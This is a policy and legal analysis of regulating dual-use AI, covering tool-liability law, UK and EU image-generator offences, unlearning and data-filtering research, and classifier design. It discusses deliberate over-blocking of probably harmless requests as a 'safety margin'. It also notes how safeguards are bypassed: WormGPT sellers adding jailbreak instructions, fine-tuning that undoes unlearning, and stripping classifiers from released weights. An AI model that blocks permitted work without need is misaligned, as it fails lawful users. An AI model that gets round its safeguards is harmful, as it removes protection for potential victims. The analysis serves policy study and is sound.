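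Section 1201 also covers any "part" of a product, so a company cannot defend a component that exists only to break digital locks by pointing to the product's other uses. Streambox sold a program that recorded internet audio and video. To obtain protected streams, the program imitated RealNetworks' official player and then ignored a setting that forbade copying. In *RealNetworks v. Streambox* (2000), a federal court in Seattle considered that part of the program separately, found that it had no other significant commercial purpose, and temporarily barred its sale.

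MDY Industries sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used a program called Warden to detect and block such software. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that MDY had marketed Glider for getting around Warden, and that this was enough to satisfy the marketing ground.

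Section 1201 permits some tools for security testing, but only if their sole purpose is testing that the system's owner has authorised. It is stricter towards suppliers than towards users. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups of users, such as blind readers who unlock e-books for use with text-to-speech software, but not companies that sell the unlocking tools.

### Liability for what customers do

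Copyright owners have also sued companies whose customers used general-purpose tools for copying. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios argued that Sony was responsible for people who recorded television programmes on its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded programmes to watch them later, which the majority considered fair use.

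The word "capable" makes this test more lenient than a primary-purpose test. A tool can pass even if most customers misuse it, as long as it has a substantial lawful use.

File-sharing companies tried to rely on that in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The studios' expert estimated that about 90 percent of the files available through their software were copyrighted works. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the remaining 10 percent was enough to protect the companies. It ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a tool with the aim of promoting infringement, even if the tool also has lawful uses. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service that courts had already found liable, and they earned more from advertising as people shared more files.

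The companies had also made no effort to filter out copyrighted files. The court treated this missing safeguard as further evidence of their intent, but noted that a failure to filter would not be enough on its own to make a company liable if its product had substantial lawful uses.

The Supreme Court narrowed liability further in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers after being notified that they had infringed copyright. The Court reversed the judgment against Cox and held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner must prove that the provider either induced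 the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that a service is "tailored to infringement" if it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. An article on Mondaq notes that people use an internet connection for everything from homework to telemedicine, so Cox's service was not tailored to infringement.

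Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) reports that Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not with limiting liability to two routes. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), she argued that courts should keep other forms of liability for helping infringers.

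*Cox* helps AI companies that know a few customers will misuse a model, but the case concerns copyright, and Cox only carried its subscribers' data. When a customer asks an AI model for an exploit, the company's own computers generate it. A court might therefore find that the company did part of the harmful act itself, a possibility *Cox* does not address.

### Tools for breaking into computers

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires its members to criminalise certain hacking tools. Article 6 covers a device or program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" offences such as breaking into a computer or intercepting its data. Making, selling or possessing such a tool is an offence only if the person intends that someone will use it for one of those crimes. The article expressly excludes tools for "the authorised testing or protection of a computer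 system".

According to the official explanatory report, the negotiators considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but decided that this would be too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal could use and relying on intent alone to protect honest users. They settled on "primarily", and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools.

Germany put Article 6 into its criminal code in 2007 as section 202c, which covers programs "whose purpose" is to commit a computer offence. The section does not include the word "primarily" or an exemption for testing. Security professionals feared prosecution for using ordinary tools, and a security company's director and a university teacher were among those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

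The court dismissed the complaints in May 2009 because the complainants faced no real risk of prosecution. It held that a program falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing computer offences, not merely because it is suitable for crime. That intention must also be outwardly visible, for example in the program's form or in how the seller promotes it. Someone who obtains real malware to test a client's defences is not liable under the section either, because he does not intend to prepare an offence.

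This reading protects dual-use tools well, but it depends on evidence of the developer's intent. It also exempts a capable tool that its developer honestly made for testers, even if criminals later adopted it.

The United Kingdom has a stricter rule for suppliers. Section 3A of its Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. A supplier who doesn't want any crime to happen can still commit the offence if he expects one. "Likely" is hard to apply to a product with thousands of customers, because each customer may be very unlikely to misuse it even though the company is nearly certain that someone will.

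### The British offences on image generators

Lawmakers have recently written purpose tests for AI models, starting with those that create sexual images of children. Britain had already banned such images, but not the models used to make them. The Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders who train an ordinary image model further on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

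Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" these images. Possessing or supplying such a thing is also an offence, and the maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. As of July 2026, the government had not brought the section into force.

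The definition suits adapters well. An adapter cannot produce images without a base model, but it facilitates their creation, so it can be illegal on its own while the base model remains lawful. If an offender merges the two, he has also adapted the merged file for that purpose. Unlike the export rules on "required" technology, the definition doesn't require anyone to locate the harmful portion of the file. Banning the whole file has little effect on lawful users, because they can still use the original model.

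The offence is less explicit about general-purpose image generators. The factsheet says it "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models for abuse, but the offence itself does not contain the words "optimise" or "primarily". A model made for several purposes would be covered if one of them was creating abuse images. The natural reading still requires that someone made or adapted the model for that use, so a developer who only knows that misuse is possible should not be covered. A defence for people who did not know or suspect what they had applies to possession and supply, but not to making or adapting.

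Section 72 has no defence based on safeguards. A developer could point to its filters as evidence that it did not make the model for abuse images, but filters would not excuse an offender who had trained a model for that purpose. Websites that store files for their users, such as those where people share thousands of adapters, commit no offence if they did not know that a file was a generator of this kind and promptly remove it once they find out.

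The same Act has a different test for fake intimate images of adults. Under *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026), in force since 29 June 2026, it is an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The prosecution need only show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would say the supplier provided the thing for that use, and does not have to prove what the supplier was thinking. The maximum sentence is three years.

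A supplier has a defence under section 99 if it proves that it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to create such images without consent. The maker of an ordinary image editor would probably not need this defence, because few people would say it supplied the editor for faking nudes, but the supplier of an app advertised for removing clothes from photographs would. If that supplier claimed that customers only upload pictures of themselves, it would have to show how it ensured this.

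### Permission to test

A developer may have to try to produce an illegal image to learn whether its model can, and in Britain the attempt could itself be a crime. Hanson (2025), writing as Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, said that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk. As a result, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed. Both offences covering generators include a defence for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, but a company would have to prove it in court after being charged.

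The government therefore took a power to authorise testers in advance. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) lets the Home Secretary make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that authorisations may carry conditions and fees, and that testers who break the conditions may face a fine. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under it until the government makes the regulations.

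The list includes the offence on generators of child abuse images and the offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult, but not the section 99 offence of making or supplying a generator of such fakes. The omission matters little to someone who tests an existing product, since section 99 does not punish possession or use. It matters more to a researcher who retrains a model to see how easily somebody could turn it into a "nudifier", because retraining is a way of adapting it. The researcher would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence. Ministers can add the section 99 offence to the list without a new Act.

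### The European ban

The European Union banned similar systems by amending its AI Act. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the ban to a scandal in late 2025, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. A ban limited to tools made mainly for such images would probably not have covered Grok, because it is a general-purpose product.

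The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies to nonconsensual, realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person, and to child sexual abuse material. The banned practices must end by 2 December 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

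A provider can break the new ban in two ways, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to generate the banned material. The other is to offer a system, whatever its intended purpose, whose design, training or functions make such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", without taking "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it. Deployers, the businesses and other organisations that use someone else's system, break the ban only if they use the system specifically to generate the material.

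The word "reproducible" probably excludes freak results. A provider has a good argument if a tester gets one banned image in a million attempts and cannot repeat it, but not if a sentence copied from an internet forum works every time. Training data could also affect what is foreseeable. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 verified abuse images through LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. Those developers had no criminal purpose, but after such a report they would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

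The Next Web reports that negotiators included the provision on safety measures to spare general-purpose models. The provision spares models with adequate measures, but it also makes the lack of such measures part of the test for banning a model. That is the reverse of *Grokster*, where a company's failure to filter could not make it liable without other evidence of intent.

In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but says that lawmakers rushed the ban and that the Act already had a proper procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. Parliament nevertheless approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

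Testing before release falls outside the AI Act, except for tests in real-world conditions, though national criminal law still applies to any illegal image a tester creates. The law is less clear for products already on the market, because an outside auditor who deliberately tries to make a system produce banned images is arguably a deployer using it for that purpose. For images of adults, the auditor can use photographs of volunteers who consent. For child abuse material, Cuatrecasas says that the ban has an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, so an auditor's position may differ between countries.

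| | UK, child abuse images | UK, fake intimate images | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose generator | Outside, unless someone makes or adapts it for such images | Outside, unless a reasonable person would say it was supplied for that use | Inside if it foreseeably produces the material and lacks adequate safeguards |
| Safeguards | No defence, but possible evidence of purpose | A defence if the supplier took all reasonable steps | Can keep a system outside the ban, unless the banned material is its purpose |
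| Safety testing | Ministers can authorise testers | Only the defence for preventing or investigating crime | Outside the Act before release, uncertain afterwards |

### The example model under a purpose test

The example model's weights would pass every purpose test written for wiretap devices, digital locks and hacking tools. The model can write a program that records calls or removes copy protection, but its developer trained it to write programs of every kind. Unlike Streambox's recorder, it has no separate part for breaking digital locks. People also use it for translation and bookkeeping, so it is capable of substantial lawful uses.

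Of the 1,000 customers who send the code-fixing request, 990 are honest and 10 are intruders. A court that counted uses would find 99 percent of them lawful. If the company adds features for accountants and gains 9,000 honest customers, the share of intruders falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but there are still 10 of them and the model helps each as much as before. A tool can therefore pass a primary-purpose test more easily just by becoming more general.

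Counting uses also leaves out how serious they are. If 990 honest customers each save $500 on a repair and 10 intrusions each cost a victim $200,000, the benefit is $495,000 and the damage is $2 million, but the product's main purpose is still lawful. Courts could weigh uses by the harm they cause, but then they would be judging whether a product is good for society, which is a much larger task than determining its purpose.

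The cybersecurity adapter has a narrower purpose, so its legal position depends more on how the company made it. If the company trained it on software flaws and their fixes, and sells it to people who maintain software, it should pass under Article 6 and section 202c. Another company might train an adapter to move through a network unnoticed, delete the logs and demand a ransom. Authorised testers sometimes imitate the first two steps, but few need to imitate the third. A prosecutor could cite the training data as the outward evidence of intention that the German court requires.

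Marketing can change the result of a primary-purpose test even when the model's weights stay the same. In 2023 a seller on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing malware and fraudulent emails. Researchers at Cato Networks reported in 2025 that later products with the same name ran on Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had added instructions for getting around the models' safeguards. Under a purpose test, a court could treat such a product as a criminal tool without casting doubt on the underlying models. This is a strength of purpose tests, since a compute threshold or benchmark would give the same result for the product and the underlying models.

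The agent harness is easy to defend if ordinary programmers use it to run tests. A harness that searches the internet for vulnerable machines and attacks them without checking who owns them would be much harder to defend. The safety classifier doesn't change the model's main purpose, but removing it and advertising the removal could be strong evidence against a seller.

### Requiring reasonable precautions

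The company's position changes if the law also requires reasonable precautions, as the European ban does. A legislature might ban any AI system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces working exploits for intruders, unless the provider has taken adequate measures to prevent it. Under that law, having 990 honest customers would no longer be a sufficient defence. The company knows that intruders will ask for exploits, so it would have to show what it does about them, and the classifier would be central to its defence.

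Such a rule covers capable general-purpose products that a purpose test would miss, but it works less well for exploits than for abuse images. Sexual images of children are illegal whoever asks for them, so a provider can block them all without turning away honest customers. An intimate image of an adult may be lawful or unlawful depending on consent, which nobody can see in the image. A provider can still refuse to make any such image of a real person, with only a modest loss to lawful users. Exploits raise the same problem, because the code doesn't show whether someone has permission to test a system, but refusing them all would stop a good deal of useful defensive work.

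A regulator could not reasonably require the classifier to stop all 10 intruders, since their requests are worded like everyone else's. The company would need other precautions, such as identity checks, and the legal test would then depend more on how the company supplies the tool than on the tool itself.

Which precautions are "reasonable" also changes over time. A developer can establish and document a model's purpose once, before release, but precautions that were adequate then may fail a month later, when someone publishes a way around them. A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond by updating the classifier. If it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier. The British and European rules do not specify whether a safeguard that users can delete is reasonable.

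## Whether a dangerous ability can be separated inside a model

Removing a safety classifier cannot give a model an ability that its weights lack. If a developer could confine a dangerous ability to one part of the weights, or keep it out altogether, a law could control that part and leave the rest alone. The definition of "required" technology assumes that such a part exists, because it covers "only that portion" responsible for the listed performance. Researchers have tried to separate dangerous abilities by removing knowledge from finished models, leaving material out of the training data, and training models so that chosen knowledge collects in weights that can be deleted.

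### Removing knowledge after training

Removing knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, saves the expense of training the model again. To find out whether it works, researchers need a test of dangerous knowledge that is safe to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but not especially dangerous in itself. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the benchmark has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

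Li's group also published an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. RMU trains the model further so that, at one layer, these numbers become noise when the text is hazardous but stay close to their old values when it is ordinary. The later layers then receive little usable information from hazardous text.

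The team tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Its score fell from 64 to 31 percent on the biology questions and from 44 to 28 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25 percent on either set. On MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, the model's score fell only from 58 to 57 percent. But the model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

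Later tests showed that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models also recovered most of the others, which they could not have learned from the new training.

Even unrelated training can undo this kind of protection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, applied a similar method called circuit breaking, then trained the model on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with bioweapons, and the protection quickly stopped working. An honest customer who adapts such a model to their own documents could therefore restore the knowledge by accident, and an official who had classified the model as harmless would have been wrong about what it contained.

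### Leaving material out of the training data

In the main experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien's group, from the research organisation EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model received all the text. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach the knowledge behind WMDP's biology questions.

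The filter had two steps. A program searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and kept any document that contained fewer than two. A small AI classifier then checked the rest and removed any it labeled hazardous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model.

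A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question scores 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test that scores each answer separately, so a model cannot compare them. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading.

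The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this resistance is small in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filter would cost less than $100. Suitable text may cost much more, since creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

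Filtering removed facts but not the ability to use them. When O'Brien's team placed a scientific abstract containing the answer before the question, the filtered models did well. The example model's harness could have the same effect if it let a filtered model search the web. A person with the same search tool could find the abstract without the model, so the added danger depends on how much the model helps them understand it.

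O'Brien's filter had to keep or remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens. If a travel article contains two sentences about malaria drugs, their method hides those sentences and lets the model learn from the rest. They filtered medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about a thirtieth. The largest models scored near chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology.

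Both kinds of filtering removed more of the targeted ability from larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn specialised facts that appear only in specialised text. They did not test whether the trend continues in the much larger models that companies sell.

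In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made filtering harder to reverse by alternating ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medicine as one trained with filtering alone.

### Viruses missing from biology models

Developers already filter the training data for some models that work with DNA and proteins instead of language. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. As a result, Evo 2 was worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them.

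*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) compares the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 before and after further training on viral sequences. In some cases this training quickly restored abilities that the data filter was meant to prevent, and even before it, the model contained some signals relevant to viruses. But Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison, so these tests cannot show how much ability the filter removed.

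Maiwald's group trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, making versions of each size with and without viral proteins in the training data. They had each model predict how mutations would affect a protein and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. For the largest model, leaving out viral proteins lowered the correlation with those measurements by 0.124 on viral proteins and barely changed it on others. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time.

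The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it was in the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A regulator could not assume that leaving a virus out of the data removes a model's ability to make predictions about it. The experiment measured knowledge of proteins and did not test anyone's ability to cause harm.

When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some viral families, the models mainly lost ability on those families. This fits the "required" test well, because an official could name the families and treat their sequences like technologies D and E. But most of the relevant sequences are already public, and the EAR exclude published information, so an export control could cover only unpublished sequences.

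### Putting knowledge where a developer can delete it

No customer, including vaccine researchers, can get the removed knowledge from a filtered model. The developer could train a second model for the researchers, but would have to pay for training twice. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, produced both versions in one training run by reserving some of the weights for the targeted subject. Their method is called selective gradient masking because it cancels some of the gradients, which are the calculated changes to each weight.

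The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a sample of articles on other subjects, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They treated the remaining articles as unlabelled and let them change any weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

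At any given level of general knowledge, this model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 5 percent more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability. It also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained without articles on those subjects.

The researchers then measured how much further training on biology each version needed to match an ordinary model:

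| How the model lost biology | Biology text needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

The ranking is more informative than the amounts, which come from a very small model.

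Selective gradient masking also tolerates missing labels, which is useful because no developer can label every document correctly. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small bilingual model but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Once the reserved weights began to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish text also changed mainly those weights. A filter with the same gaps in its labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

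Roland's group extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their 800-million-weight model had removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Because each of the four modules can be switched on or off separately, a provider could offer 16 versions of one model. Switching a module off removed about as much ability as filtering did, with little effect on performance on general text. The lost ability was also about as hard to restore with a small amount of further training as it was after filtering.

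The same team tried an arrangement closer to the example model, training a base model without the four subjects and then a separate adapter for each. The adapters did about as well as the modules individually but generally did worse in combination. An official could reasonably treat such an adapter as the "required" portion, because the base model never learned the subject. The example model's base weights, however, were trained on everything and scored 60 on the hypothetical hacking benchmark before the company added its adapter.

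*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to add a removable part to an existing mixture-of-experts model. Such models send each token through only a few of their many groups of weights, called experts. The method adds new experts, moves hazardous biology or cybersecurity knowledge into them, and deletes them before public release. This would let a developer avoid training a new model from scratch. But the knowledge starts in the original weights, and the method relies partly on RMU to remove what remains there.

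### Specialised knowledge and general skill

The cybersecurity module is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because Roland and colleagues trained it on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers, not whether it could break into a computer. A model could lose the facts and vocabulary of security research and still find flaws in code. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

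O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text, which do not depend on precise knowledge. Programming is a skill rather than a tendency, but models can also learn it from widespread sources. Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name and then copies in whatever the user types. Noticing the missing length check could help a programmer fix the bug or an intruder overwrite the neighbouring memory. Ordinary programs that do check the length can teach a model to notice when the check is missing. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove much of the material that teaches careful programming.

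The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this view by linking AI systems' particular skill at finding flaws in public code to the availability of large training datasets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides further support. Beam's developers removed exploit collections, malware source code and practical guidance on hacking operations from its training data, but still rated its offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded" after testing it on 50 hacking challenges. That rating does not show how much ability the filter removed, which would require a comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

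Hacking also involves more than programming. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) argues that coding assistants have an easier job because they can read the source code, run tests and work without an opponent trying to deceive them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that training data can also be scarce, since records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain and labelling malware takes time and expertise.

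Some hacking abilities may therefore be easier to separate than others. Finding flaws in available code seems to depend largely on programming skill, while staying hidden in a company's network for months may depend more on specialised records that a developer could leave out. Even if a developer could separate this knowledge, removing it would hinder lawful work, because defenders use those records too. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs an attacker's ability to stay hidden with a defender's ability to detect and respond to threats, and a defender who writes detection rules has to know how intruders hide.

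### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview to hack. This statement is prominent evidence that hacking ability can follow from general skill. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the same account, but it is a news summary, not an independent check of how Anthropic trained the model.

A company can avoid training a model to hack and still leave security material in its general training data. Public code and websites include bug reports, working exploits and solutions to hacking contests, so a model can learn from them without anyone intending it. Anthropic's account is therefore evidence that a model can gain hacking ability without its developer aiming for it, but it does not show that the ability would appear without any specialised material.

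The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it better at cyber tasks than earlier leading models, in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. These results confirm that the ability is real, but they do not show how the model acquired it.

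Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The two companies could have got similar results because hacking ability comes with general progress, or because both used more security data.

Comparing cyber scores with general scores across many models would help, but few such comparisons have been published. Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause, because developers that spend more on training often improve the training data on many subjects at once. Twin models, like those Maiwald's group trained with and without virus data, would be better evidence.

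### What a law could point to

Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses is the best candidate for separate legal control, because it comes from a recognisable set of papers and sequences and most users of a general-purpose model never need it. If the example model's developer trained it with a removable virology module, an export rule could require a licence for the module and for any copy of the model that includes it. A foreign vaccine laboratory could apply for the full version, while translators, accountants and programmers could use the rest without a licence.

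The rule would have to define when an ability counts as absent. A low score on a virology test would not be enough, because a model that has only unlearned the subject might score low and then recover it after a little training. Officials could require the score to stay low after a fixed amount of further training, but they would have to choose that amount. They would also have to decide whether to give the model relevant papers during the test, since filtering the training data does not stop a model from using papers it is given later.

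Nuclear weapons knowledge might also be separable, because it is similarly specialised. The evidence is weaker, since Roland's nuclear physics module was trained and tested on research text, not on weapons work.

A developer has no comparable part to remove for the code-fixing request. The cybersecurity adapter is a separate file, but the example model can find flaws with its base weights alone, and it needs that ability to repair the code. A law could still treat added training material, such as working exploits, like technologies D and E, but the model would keep the ability that comes from ordinary programming.

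That conclusion would change if researchers trained two large models that differed only in their exposure to security material, and the filtered one repaired programs just as well but could rarely exploit the flaws it found. The gap would also have to persist after further training. The case for separating virology would weaken if larger models could work out the missing facts from general biology, or if a filtered model with access to published papers helped a novice as much as an unfiltered one. The controlled experiments described here do not rule out either result, because they used models with about 7 billion weights or fewer, and many tested harmless stand-ins such as medicine or Wikipedia's biology articles.

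## How safeguards sort lawful from harmful requests

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous ability from the weights can still control which requests the model answers. It can train the model to refuse some requests, run classifiers alongside it and search past conversations for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes all three safeguards for that model. Anthropic expects each to fail sometimes and relies on using them together.

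### What information each safeguard has

In refusal training, the developer shows the model many example requests paired with the desired responses, including refusals, and adjusts the weights until the model responds in the same way. The finished model can use only what is in the conversation, including the request, any attached files and anything the user says about themselves, and it cannot check whether any of this is true.

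A safety classifier has the same text and can also read the answer as the model writes it, which helps when a request is vague. If a customer asks for a "test" and the model begins writing a program that takes full control of a machine, the classifier has more information from the answer than from the request, but it still can't tell who will run the program or on whose computer.

Monitoring after the fact covers many conversations at once, so it provides the best evidence of a user's purpose. An account that submits code from 40 unrelated companies in a week may belong to an intruder, though it may also belong to a busy consultant. By the time monitoring flags an intruder, the model has already answered, so the company can close the account but can't take back any exploit the model provided.

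Monitoring also requires records, which some business customers do not want a developer to keep. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that will store the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until it is available, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention.

### How a classifier decides

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked help with purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model then wrote examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers, and the team trained the classifiers on them.

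One classifier checked the request. Another estimated, after each token of the answer, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

The developer chooses the threshold. Sharma's team tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a test set without exceeding certain limits on mistakes. Under one limit, the system could block at most 5 percent of harmless single requests in a public collection of conversations.

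*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation and works in two stages. The first stage is a probe, which uses numbers the main model has already computed while processing the text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the score is high, a second classifier examines the request and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. It can flag exchanges on weak evidence because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing time but does not turn a user away.

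### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and illustrates it with a scale from benign to ambiguous to harmful requests. Building a chain of exploits counts as harmful on this scale, and finding vulnerabilities counts as ambiguous. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked harmful and ambiguous requests, along with the probably benign ones closest to them. Anthropic made this margin much wider than for any earlier model.

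A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through by mistake. It also limits the damage from some jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. If a jailbreak moves the boundary only slightly, it unblocks requests that were probably harmless anyway.

The margin initially covered almost all of biology. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. It chose to inconvenience biologists so that everyone else could use the model sooner.

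A blocked request to Fable 5 usually goes to a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer. Wrongly blocking an honest user therefore does less harm, but the fallback is safe only if the weaker model gives an attacker little help.

A safeguard also needs a wider margin if users can see it. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's restrictions on some requests about developing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the company later apologised, made the restrictions visible and warned that its classifiers might block more harmless requests. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower. A law that required companies to tell users about every block could therefore lead them to block more harmless requests.

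### Why most blocks can fall on lawful users

Suppose the example model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1 percent are malicious. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest.

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Lawful | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,980 | 989,020 |

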